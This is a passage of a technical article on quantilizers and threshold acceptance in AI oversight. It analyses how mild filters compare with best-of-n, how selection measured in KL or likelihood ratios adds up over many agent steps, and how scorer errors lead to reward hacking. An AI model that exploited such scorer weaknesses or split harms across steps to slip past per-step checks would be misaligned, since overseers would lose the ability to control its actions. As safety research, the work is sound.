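# Repeated threshold acceptance: whether many mild filters add up to strong optimization

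## Accepting an action because it clears a threshold

Under threshold acceptance, a model proposes an action, an overseer (a person or a second model) scores it, and the AI system takes the action if the score clears a set bar. AI safety researchers study this rule as a milder alternative to taking the highest-scoring action. Scores rarely measure exactly what people want, and optimizing hard for an imperfect score tends to select actions whose scores are too high. Most of the theory covers single decisions. But AI agents now take many actions in a row within one task, and developers retrain models on outputs that passed a filter, so the same mild test can apply hundreds of times. Whether the result is still mild depends on what each acceptance does and how the acceptances combine.

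Suppose a coding agent has a bug to fix. A model trained on the work of human engineers proposes a patch roughly like one those engineers might have written. A second model estimates the probability that the patch will work. If the estimate is above 0.5, the agent applies the patch. Otherwise, the first model draws new patches until one is accepted. The base distribution is the distribution of the first model's patches before any selection. The second model's estimate is the proxy score, a stand-in for the patch's true value, which nobody can observe at the time. The acceptance rate is the share of proposals from the base distribution that score above the threshold, and resampling is drawing again after a rejection.

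In argmax reranking, the system instead draws several patches from the same proposer, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n draws this is best-of-n, a common way to get better answers from language models.

Coding agents already work under both rules. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed 492 software issues with 22 attempted fixes each, all scored by a language model. With only one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the scorer rejected correct patches and nothing replaced them. A rejection without a new draw is a veto. The rest of this section assumes resampling unless it mentions a veto.

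### Why the highest score is suspect

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes a popular form of it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An invented example with three possible outputs shows how this can happen.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
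| A | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The proxy is fairly accurate on A and B, the two common outputs, and ranks them correctly, but it badly overrates C. An argmax over all three therefore picks C, the worst output. A threshold of 0.6 accepts both A and C, but A is far more common, so 96% of accepted outputs are A. The average true value of accepted outputs is 0.87, compared with 0.74 without selection.

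With these numbers, best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse as n grows. The average true value peaks at 0.83 with four draws and falls to 0.29 with 100. It falls because C wins whenever it is in the batch, and by 35 draws it is more likely than not to be there. Extra draws don't hurt the threshold rule in this way, because it stops at the first output that passes. The example favors the threshold rule, since the output with the scoring error is rare. If C were common, the threshold rule would often accept it.

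In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually comes from whoever overestimated the item most. They prove, under fairly general conditions, that as n grows, the true reward from best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The true reward can therefore improve steadily, so a peak followed by a collapse is common but not certain.

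How much harm selecting on a proxy does depends on the tail of the proxy's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models the proxy as the true goal plus an error. When the error follows a normal distribution, only a weak form of Goodhart's law appears. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own, the proxy and the goal correlate negatively among the top proxy scores, so a higher score there means a worse option on average. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show that for some problems the shortfall from best-of-N grows at least like √N·ε, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of draws and ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error over the base distribution. Even if the average error is small, the shortfall can be large when N is large, because selecting from more draws makes it more likely that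 the chosen option has a large error.

Training a scorer on more data improves results, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxy scorers on between 600 and 300,000 human-style preference comparisons and measured the highest true reward each could achieve, with N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data (R² of 0.992). A plain logarithm fits almost equally well (0.990), so the exact relationship is uncertain. Under either fit, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data.

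Goodhart's law also covers several different failures. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, separates four:

- Regressional: the score is value plus noise, and a top score usually includes lucky noise.
- Causal: the score tracks something that accompanies value without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the case of answer length, which can go with informative answers, so that selecting on it yields longer answers that are no better.
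- Extremal: the relation between score and value holds for ordinary options and breaks at the far end.
- Adversarial: some agent manipulates the score on purpose.

According to *Embedded Agency*, these tend to appear in roughly that order as optimization gets stronger. That is a good reason to select mildly, and a reason to worry about mild selections that accumulate.

The argmax can still be the better choice, because a threshold also has a ceiling: a scorer that sometimes passes wrong answers will keep passing them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that resampling cannot lower the scorer's false-positive rate, whatever the compute budget. Iyengar gives the exact formula for a single task. If a draw is accepted with probability s, and is both correct and accepted with probability a, then N draws give a correct answer with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), which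 levels off at a/s. The argmax levels off at the precision of the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than a/s.

Iyengar found that taking the top score beat accept-or-reject judging on one benchmark but not on another. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, taking the top score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak scorers, reached 86–93%, against about 81% for accept-or-reject judging by language models. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it got about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. These comparisons changed both the scorer and the rule, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the two rules under one imperfect scorer. The conference version reports that rejection sampling (resampling until something passes) beats best-of-n (taking the top-scoring of n samples) for fixed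 compute.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized mild selection as the quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks options by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough.

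The full definition, close to the one in Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, needs some care about ties. Write p(a) for the base probability of action a and s(a) for its proxy score, and fix q between 0 and 1. Let M be the lowest cutoff for which the actions scoring strictly above it have total base probability at most q. The quantilizer then chooses a with probability Q(a), where

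- Q(a) = p(a)/q if s(a) is above M,
- Q(a) = 0 if s(a) is below M,
- actions scoring exactly M share whatever probability is left.

At q = 1, this is the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes the argmax over everything the base distribution can produce.

Resampling until an action clears the threshold gives the same distribution as the definition. Let q be the acceptance rate. The probability of k − 1 rejections followed by a particular passing action a is (1 − q)^(k−1)·p(a), and summing over all k gives p(a)/q. The average number of draws is 1/q. The likelihood ratio, which is an outcome's probability after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution, is 1/q for every outcome that passes and 0 for every outcome that fails.

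Accepting outputs above a threshold differs from quantilizing only when scores tie. With the outputs A, B and C from the table, a threshold can give acceptance rates of only 0.02, 0.52 or 1, because it accepts either every sample of a given output or none. A 0.1-quantilizer on the same outputs would pick C a fifth of the time and A otherwise, for an average true value of 0.76. The difference vanishes when scores are finely graded.

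Choosing the action at random matters as much as the threshold. An agent told only to find an action above the threshold can search without limit and return the highest-scoring action, which clears the threshold if any action does. MIRI raises a version of this worry, that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer because maximizing is such an effective way to satisfice. A quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer if doing so has low probability under the base distribution.

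### Fixed bars and relative bars

An overseer can fix the score cutoff ("accept anything above 0.5") or the fraction accepted ("accept from the top tenth of current proposals"). For one decision with a known base distribution, the two are interchangeable because each cutoff corresponds to an acceptance rate. They differ when the proposer changes. A fixed cutoff that passes 10% of one model's proposals might pass 60% of a better model's, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to about 1.7. Accepting only from the top tenth keeps the ratio at 10 and raises the score needed to pass as proposals improve, however good they already are.

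*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a fixed threshold. Its agent collects every state whose observed reward is at least δ and chooses among them uniformly at random. This works well if states with truly high reward greatly outnumber those whose observed reward is corrupted. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence that a sensible fixed threshold can exist. On a harmlessness score from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The method based on this finding still maximizes helpfulness and uses thresholds only for secondary qualities.

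The same threshold can be stricter for one proposer than for another. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers, on mathematics answers from a large and a small version of Llama 3.1. Under 16 of the 19, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each proposer so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the count dropped to 9 of 19, about what chance would give. This adjustment requires labelled answers, which an overseer may not have.

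In practice, a relative threshold usually applies to a finite batch: the system draws n proposals and chooses at random among the best k. No action's probability can rise more than n/k-fold, because action a appears n·p(a) times in the batch on average, and each appearance is chosen with probability at most 1/k. Setting k = 1 gives best-of-n, with a cap of n. Best-of-n is therefore also fairly mild when n is small and fixed, but its cap rises with every extra draw.

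### The 1/q bound and why the quantilizer is optimal

Taylor's guarantee concerns costs that the proxy score misses. Let c(a) be a hidden cost, never negative, about which the overseer knows nothing else. For every action, Q(a) is at most p(a)/q: this holds with equality above the cutoff, trivially below it, and at the cutoff because tied actions share only the leftover probability. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

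Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ p(a)·c(a).

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. The limit is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. The expected cost reaches this limit when every costly action clears the threshold.

A rule must obey the cap to satisfy this bound for every possible cost. If a rule chooses some action a* with probability above p(a*)/q, and all the hidden cost falls on a*, then the rule's expected cost exceeds 1/q times the base cost. An argmax fails in this way because it gives probability 1 to an action that may have had a base probability of one in a million.

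Among all rules that respect the cap, the quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score. Let P be any other rule with P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action, and look at the product

(Q(a) − P(a))·(s(a) − M).

The product (Q(a) − P(a))·(s(a) − M) is never negative. Above the cutoff, Q(a) is at the cap, so neither factor is negative. Below it, Q(a) is zero, so neither factor is positive. At the cutoff, the second factor is zero. The sum of the product over all actions is therefore not negative either. Since Q and P both add up to 1, the terms with M cancel in that sum, which leaves Σ Q(a)·s(a) ≥ Σ P(a)·s(a). The same reasoning explains why someone filling a bag with goods in limited supply should take the most valuable ones first.

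Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer both have a cap of 10. With continuous scores, the best-of-10 winner averages about the 91st percentile of the base distribution, while the quantilizer's choice averages the 95th. Best-of-10 sometimes selects a middling proposal from a weak batch, and it reaches its cap only at the very top, where the score is least trustworthy.

The best rule depends on what is assumed about the score's errors. Huang and colleagues instead assume a bound on the score's mean squared error under the base distribution. Their algorithm also uses rejection sampling, but it accepts a proposal with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a floor, so the chance of acceptance rises gradually rather than jumping at a threshold. The likelihood ratio still has a fixed cap. In their theory and in tests on grade-school mathematics problems, extra draws did not cause the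 decline that best-of-n showed.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so that distribution has to be safe to begin with. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from, and there is no very good answer. A model of human behaviour, for example, is an estimate, and if it has learned a rare, harmful habit that happens to score well, selection makes that habit up to 1/q times more common.

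Even if the base distribution copies human behaviour perfectly, its average harm may be too high for a quantilizer's guarantee to be useful, because the guarantee divides that average by q. Suppose hidden harm ranges from 0 to 1 and ordinary actions average 0.2. The bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is then 2, which is twice the worst possible harm and so rules out nothing. If ordinary actions average 0.0001, the bound is 0.001, which is useful. In Carey's version of the guarantee, if the base distribution's expected hidden harm is at most k, true performance is at least the expected proxy score minus k/q. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the possible loss by 90k, so the expected proxy score has to improve by more than that to justify the change.

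The guarantee also depends on the condition that hidden costs are never negative. Human actions may have large unmeasured harms that large unmeasured benefits happen to offset, so the average looks harmless. Selecting on the proxy can keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey proved that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution keeps any guarantee.

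Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games where the proxy reward differed from the real goal. They beat the agents trained to maximize the proxy in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained to copy the top-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers.

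The theorem covers only a single choice, and MIRI's announcement notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that takes a hundred steps, each accepted from the top tenth of its proposals, meets the tenfold bound at every step. That leaves open whether the hidden cost of the whole run is at most ten times the base cost or could reach 10^100 times the base cost.

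## Measuring how much selection a run of acceptances applies

The product of a hundred likelihood ratios of 10, 10^100, is an upper bound on how much likelier any one outcome of the run can become. It doesn't measure how far a typical run departs from the base distribution, or how much the selection raises the score. The order in which two selection rules rank can depend on which of these three quantities an overseer uses.

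### Three measures

Write p(x) for the base probability of an outcome x and Q(x) for its probability after selection.

- The largest likelihood ratio is the highest value of Q(x)/p(x) over all outcomes.
- The KL divergence is the average of log2(Q(x)/p(x)) when outcomes come from Q. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Many papers use natural logarithms and get nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.
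- The score gained is the average proxy score under Q minus the average under p.

The first two measures belong to a family of divergences that Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) describe in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. The family has a parameter called the order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order infinity is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so the KL divergence can't exceed the log of the largest ratio, though it can be much smaller.

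That gap matters for rare disasters. Suppose an outcome has a base probability of one in a million. If the largest ratio is 2, its probability after selection is at most two in a million. A KL of 1 bit allows a probability of about 7%, because a large increase in a rare outcome's probability adds little to an average. The quantilizer's guarantee on hidden costs therefore depends on limiting the largest ratio, and a KL limit of the same nominal size guarantees much less.

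Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result about scores in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If scores under the base distribution have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of high scores falls more slowly than any exponential, then a selected distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. The construction moves a small probability, c/t, onto scores above t. This adds roughly c to the average however large t is, while the KL approaches zero as t grows. With a light tail, the construction fails, and a bound on the KL does bound the average score.

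The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have required about 19 bits of KL and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might do better, but those tests gave no evidence that it is easy to find large increases in reward that require almost no KL.

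The score gained may help compare different optimization methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning against the same proxy scorers, and reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar amount of optimization. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting the score. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the true score against the proxy score. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, and suggested the proxy score as another possible measure.

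A higher proxy score doesn't necessarily mean more true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold without limit brings the average true value of accepted options back to the base average, even as their proxy scores keep rising.

### Redraws and vetoes

For threshold acceptance with resampling, the first two measures are nearly the same. If the acceptance rate is a, every outcome that passes has the same likelihood ratio, 1/a, so the average log ratio equals the maximum and the KL divergence is log2(1/a) bits. Van Erven and Harremoës use this as their first example, showing that restricting a distribution to a set gives the same divergence at every order.

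A filter with an acceptance rate of 0.9 applies 0.15 bits of selection, a rate of 0.5 applies 1 bit, and a rate of 0.1 applies 3.3 bits. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this kind of filter as updating the base distribution on the evidence that the output is acceptable. Outputs that pass keep the same odds relative to one another.

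An overseer can estimate the KL from the number of draws, without knowing the acceptance rate a. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows how. If the first acceptable proposal is draw number M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) nats. Acceptance on the first draw counts as zero, on the second as 1 nat and on the third as 1.5. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1 − a)^k, so on average the estimate equals the sum of (1 − a)^k/k over all k, which is ln(1/a), the KL. A single estimate is noisy, but adding the estimates over a long run would give a usable total even if the acceptance rate varied from step to step.

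A veto replaces each rejected proposal with a default (no action, or a fixed safe one) instead of redrawing. At that step, passing actions keep their base probabilities, failing actions drop to zero, and only the default gains probability. The factor of 1/a comes entirely from redrawing, which redistributes the rejected probability among the actions that pass.

The standard measures handle vetoes badly. Suppose the default action passes the filter, has a base probability of 0.001, and gains another 0.5 from vetoed proposals. Its ratio is then 501, and the KL is about 4.5 bits, against 1 bit for resampling at the same threshold. If the base distribution never proposes the default, both measures are infinite. These values are high because the default becomes common, which is harmless if the default is harmless, so they don't show that the veto selects more strongly than resampling. A sensible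 check is to leave the default out of the calculation and examine it separately.

A veto lowers performance, as Iyengar found with coding agents. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a veto replaces everything in the lower half with a default that scores 0, the average score falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

### Two rules with the same average score

Even for one decision, which rule counts as milder can depend on the measure. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, redrawing until a score falls in the top half gives an average score of 0.75. Best-of-3 gives the same average, because the highest of three uniform scores averages 0.75.

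The KL of best-of-n takes a short calculation. The highest of n uniform scores is below u with probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The base density is 1 everywhere, which makes n·u^(n−1) the likelihood ratio as well. It peaks at n when u = 1. The KL in nats is the average of its logarithm under selection:

KL = ln n + (n − 1)·(average of ln u for the winner).

For a single uniform score, −ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest of n such values, and the smallest averages 1/n. Hence

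KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 3 this is 0.43 nats, or 0.62 bits. The calculation uses only the ranking of scores, so the formula holds for any continuous score.

The third rule, exponential tilting, multiplies each base probability by e^(λs), where s is the score and λ sets the strength, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a given average score, no other rule has a lower KL. All three rules in the table have an average score of 0.75.

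| Rule | Largest likelihood ratio | KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Top half, with redraws | 2 | 1 |
| Best of 3 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Exponential tilting | 3.7 | 0.59 |

Ranking the rules by largest ratio gives the reverse of ranking them by KL. The threshold is the mildest by largest ratio and the harshest by KL because it raises the probability of everything in the top half by the same modest factor and removes the bottom half. Best-of-3, like best-of-10 earlier, raises the probability of the highest-scoring outputs the most. An overseer who worries about a rare, high-scoring disaster should therefore prefer the threshold, while someone who mainly wants to preserve the model's general behaviour might prefer the other two.

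Beirami and colleagues reach the same ranking on KL. In their examples, best-of-n beats the base model more often than a threshold does at equal KL, and comes close to the best possible trade-off. The threshold uses computation more efficiently, needing two draws on average here against three for best-of-n. Best-of-n isn't always so close to the optimum, though. In an example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it stays far from the tilted distribution until n reaches about 50.

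Ties also make the formula inaccurate. Beirami and colleagues show that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers used as the exact KL of best-of-n, is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest case has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability, so the true KL never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. At n = 8 the formula gives 1.74 bits, but the true value is 0.96. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives conditions for equality, which include a continuous score and a different score for every output. The formula is a good approximation when the same output rarely appears twice in a batch.

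### A thousand decisions

When a system makes K independent decisions, the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its actions, both before and after selection, so the likelihood ratios multiply. Their logarithms add, and so do the KL divergences. With acceptance rates a₁ to a_K, the run has a likelihood ratio of 1/(a₁·a₂·…·a_K) and a KL divergence equal to the sum of log2(1/a_i).

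Even a lenient filter applies a lot of selection over many acceptances. If it passes 90% of proposals, a thousand acceptances come to 152 bits and a ratio of about 6 × 10^45. If it passes half, they come to 1,000 bits and a ratio of 2^1000, or about 10^301. Just fifteen acceptances in a row at that rate come to 15 bits, which is more than the roughly 14 bits from the largest best-of-n experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which drew 60,000 answers per prompt.

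Suppose each decision's score has a standard normal distribution under the base distribution, and the run's score is the sum of these scores. Accepting only the top half at each step raises the expected score by √(2/π), or about 0.798, per decision, and by about 798 over a run of 1,000 decisions.

The overseer could instead score complete episodes and accept the top half. The sum of 1,000 independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of √1000, or about 31.6, so this rule gains only about 31.6 × 0.798, or 25. Although both rules accept the top half, applying the rule to each of the 1,000 scores separately gains more than thirty times as much.

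Drawing 2^1000 complete episodes and keeping the best is a useful benchmark, though no possible computer could do it. The highest of that many normal values is on average about 37.1 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 1,174. Mroueh proves that when scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no selection rule can gain more than √(2σ²·KL), where KL is in nats and σ² is the variance for a normal score. For a thousand bits and a variance of 1,000, this limit is about 1,177, only slightly above the benchmark's gain.

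A normal distribution has no highest value, so a true argmax has no finite score in this example. The last column of the table therefore uses uniform scores between 0 and 1, which have a maximum of 1.

| Rule over 1,000 decisions | Largest ratio | KL (bits) | Gain, normal scores | Total, uniform scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Top half of whole episodes | 2 | 1 | 25 | 507 |
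| Top half at each step | 2^1000 | 1,000 | 798 | 750 |
| Best of 2^1000 whole episodes | 2^1000 | 999 | 1,174 | 814 |
| True argmax | no limit | no limit | no limit | 1,000 |

The third and fourth rules have the same largest ratio and almost the same KL, yet their scores differ a lot. A whole-episode threshold that passes only the top 2^−1000 of episodes would match the per-step filter exactly on both measures and still gain about 1,174. The per-step filter has to apply one bit of selection to every decision, so unlike a rule that ranks complete episodes, it can't accept a poor action in one place for the sake of an excellent one elsewhere.

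The per-step filter uses its bits inefficiently. Under the base distribution, about one episode in 2^465 gains 798 or more, so a threshold on the whole episode could guarantee that gain with 465 bits of selection instead of 1,000. But finding such an episode by redrawing whole episodes would take around 2^465 attempts, while the per-step filter reaches that gain with about 2,000 proposals. The best reason to take accumulation seriously is that filtering step by step can apply an amount of selection that would be infeasible to apply to complete episodes.

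Best-of-3 at each step also totals 750 with uniform scores. Its largest ratio is 3^1000, or about 10^477, and its KL is 623 bits. The disagreement between the measures, which looked minor for one decision, is therefore much larger over the whole run. Best-of-3's largest ratio is about 10^176 times that of threshold acceptance, but its KL is 377 bits lower.

Totals of this kind can also mislead when put into a curve that describes a single decision. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted the true score as d·(α − β·d), where d is the square root of the KL in nats and α and β are constants. As d increases, the true score rises and then falls. Suppose a rule that applies 1 bit of selection per decision follows this curve, with invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2. Over 1,000 independent decisions whose true scores add up, the true gain is about 694. Putting the run's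 total of 1,000 bits into the curve would instead predict a loss of about 112. That prediction is wrong because the curve assumes all the selection falls on one choice, while here each choice gets 1 bit.

### The compounding argument

MIRI's warning that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games has an argument behind it that can be set out in premises:

1. Each acceptance can multiply the probability of an action by up to 1/a.
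2. Over a run of decisions, these ratios multiply.
3. A large enough product permits whatever an argmax would choose.

The tempting conclusion is that a long run of mild filters amounts to an argmax.

The first premise holds for resampling but not for vetoes, because a veto can raise the probability of only the default action. If decisions are independent, a run that contains no default action therefore has at most its base probability, however many vetoes the overseer was prepared to issue.

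The second premise follows from arithmetic when the decisions are independent. It doesn't determine expected harm, which depends on whether harm arises at single steps or from combinations of them. The premise also concerns fresh decisions. Filtering the same candidates again at the same fixed bar removes nothing. By contrast, *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n, when each round starts from the last round's output, converges on a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

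The third premise is also true, but "permits" is too weak to support the conclusion. Once the cap on the likelihood ratio times a run's base probability reaches 1, the cap permits that run to occur with probability 1, so the quantilizer's guarantee offers no protection against it. This does not show that the system ever produces the run.

How close top-half filtering comes to the argmax run depends on the number of options at each decision, as two invented cases show. In the first, each of 1,000 decisions has two equally likely options with different scores. The top half is the single better option, so the filter produces exactly the argmax run with one bit of selection per decision. In the second, each of 1,000 decisions has a million equally likely options, so the argmax run has a base probability of 10^−6000. Top-half filtering multiplies this by about 10^301, which raises it only to about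 10^−5699, because half a million equally likely options remain at every step. Producing the argmax run with certainty would take almost 20,000 bits.

The cap can also allow runs that the filter almost never produces. In the uniform-score example, runs that pass the per-step filter total 750 on average. Runs that total 800 or more have a combined base probability of roughly 2^−896, so a cap of 2^1000 doesn't limit how likely they can become. But the chance that the filter produces one is less than one in 10^26, because it gives the same boost to every run that passes all 1,000 steps. This is Korbak and colleagues' point about conditioning, applied to a whole run.

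The compounding argument therefore shows that the per-step guarantee gives no useful worst-case limit on some long runs. To conclude that these runs behave like an argmax, we also need to assume that the accepted set at each step contains little besides the actions an argmax would choose. Whether this holds depends on the number of serious alternatives and on what the scorer rewards, and can't be determined by counting acceptances.

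### Quantilizers as optimizers with few bits

According to a more direct argument, a quantilizer is effectively an optimizer, because a p-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into log2(1/p) bits. A quantilizer with p = 2^−100 would then perform about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to 100-bit strategies.

The argument needs a base distribution in which any strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of at least about 2^−n. Generating strategies by flipping coins to write programs would give such a distribution. The equivalence then holds in both directions, up to a constant number of bits, c.

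The best strategy of n bits or fewer has a base probability of at least 2^−(n+c). A quantilizer that accepts only the top 2^−(n+c) of strategies must therefore choose that strategy or one that scores at least as well, so it performs no worse than the optimizer.

For the other direction, a pseudorandom generator can produce a long list of samples from the base distribution. About one sample in 2^n belongs to the top 2^−n, so the first such sample should appear around position 2^n. Specifying that position takes about n bits, plus a constant c for the generator and the instruction to use it. An optimizer with n + c bits can therefore specify a strategy that meets the quantilizer's threshold.

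This is a weaker objection to quantilizers than it seems. Any strategy the short-output optimizer chooses has a base probability of at least 2^−(n+c), so its likelihood ratio is at most 2^(n+c). The quantilizer's bound on hidden costs therefore also applies to the optimizer, up to a constant factor. Relative to the base distribution, both are mild only when n is small.

How much a given number of bits of selection can achieve also depends heavily on the base distribution. Random motor commands would leave a robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over them needs an extremely small p to do anything useful. With a model of human behaviour as the base, p = 1/4 may be enough. That quantilizer can be pictured as a human imitator, which supplies nearly all of the competence, plus an optimizer that contributes two bits, enough to pick one of four human-like proposals.

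To extend the equivalence to a filter that acts at each step, the comparison has to treat the whole run as one strategy. Applying the equivalence separately to every decision introduces the constant c each time. If c is 10, a thousand one-bit filters then correspond to somewhere between 1,000 and 11,000 bits, a range too wide to be useful.

On that reading, half of the claim holds. Under the base distribution, one run in 2^1000 passes a top-half filter at all 1,000 steps. An optimizer with about 1,000 bits could pick out such a run from a pseudorandom list, so it can match the filter's result. If the score at each step is standard normal, the optimizer does better, with a total score of 1,174 against the filter's 798.

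The other half fails because the filter doesn't control what its bits select for. Suppose a lock has a code of 20 binary digits. An agent proposes the digits one at a time by coin flip, attaching a short written comment to each, and the overseer accepts the top half of proposals at every step. If the scorer knows the code and ranks correct digits above wrong ones, every accepted digit is correct and the lock always opens. If the scorer can't tell the digits apart and grades only the comments, the filter still applies the same ratio of 2^20, or 20 bits. But the lock then opens about once in a million runs, as it would with no filter, whereas an optimizer that applied 20 bits to the digits would open it every time.

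The same problem arises when some decisions matter much more than others. If 999 decisions hardly matter and success depends on finding a one-in-a-million option at the remaining one, the per-step filter doubles the chance of finding it, to two in a million. The other 999 bits go to decisions where they gain almost nothing. A whole-run optimizer would need to apply only 20 of its 1,000 bits to the decision that matters.

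For a step-by-step filter, the sum of the log2(1/a_i) measures the total selection applied, which a whole-run optimizer could match or exceed. How much of that selection goes toward raising the run's final score depends on how accurately the scorer identifies, at each step, the actions that lead to a high final score.

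## Repeated quantilization of independent decisions

When a 0.1-quantilizer makes a single choice, its expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. Over a run of such choices, the limit depends on how the harms from separate choices combine. Taylor analyzed this in September 2015 for independent decisions, where no choice changes the options or scores in any other.

### Two games, chosen separately or together

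In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each game, it names a number between 0 and 1, and its score is that number. The base distribution chooses both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 12.5%.

If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it picks each number from the top eighth of the range, so the pair falls in the square [0.875, 1] × [0.875, 1]. If it quantilizes the two games jointly, it picks from the top eighth of pairs ranked by their total, which are those that sum to at least 1.5. These pairs form a right triangle with two sides of length 0.5 and an area of 0.125.

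Joint selection makes each accepted pair 8 times as likely as before, so the expected hidden cost can rise at most 8-fold. The small square has an area of 1/64, so separate selection makes each pair in it 64 times as likely. Suppose all the hidden cost comes from pairs inside that square. A pair falls there with probability 1/64 under the base distribution, 1/8 under joint selection, and 1 under separate selection, so the expected cost rises 8-fold under joint selection and 64-fold under separate selection.

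Separate selection has a higher average score (1.875) than joint selection (1.667) or the base distribution (1). But a joint quantilizer with q = 1/64, which has the same 64-fold cap as separate selection, averages 1.882. The advantage of choosing jointly is small here because there are only two games.

### Costs that add up

The picture is much better if the hidden cost is additive, meaning that it is the sum of separate harms from each decision. Write the total cost of K decisions as c₁ + … + c_K, where c_i depends only on the action at decision i and is never negative. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the single-decision bound applies to each of them:

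E_Q[c₁ + … + c_K] = E_Q[c₁] + … + E_Q[c_K]

≤ (1/q)·E_p[c₁] + … + (1/q)·E_p[c_K]

= (1/q)·E_p[c₁ + … + c_K].

Here E_Q is the average after selection and E_p is the average under the base distribution. The factor is still 1/q for any K. After a thousand top-half filters, a particular run may be 2^1000 times as likely as before, but the expected value of an additive cost has at most doubled, because each term depends on one action and no single action has become more than twice as likely.

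In the two games, for example, suppose that naming a number of 0.875 or more costs 1 in either game, whatever happens in the other. The expected cost is then 0.25 under the base distribution and 2 under separate selection, an 8-fold increase. The same numbers produced the 64-fold increase when they caused harm only in combination.

The bound is relative, so the absolute harm still grows with the length of the run. If an ordinary engineer's patch does 0.001 units of hidden harm on average, a thousand such patches do 1 unit, and a thousand patches accepted by a top-half filter do at most 2 units. That's no worse than assigning the same thousand patches as separate one-step tasks.

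### Harms that take more than one decision

Many ordinary harms aren't additive. Suppose a coding agent edits two parts of a web application. One edit might delete a check on user input in the browser code because the server repeats it. The other might delete the server's check because the browser code has one. Either edit alone is harmless, but together they leave the application with no check on user input.

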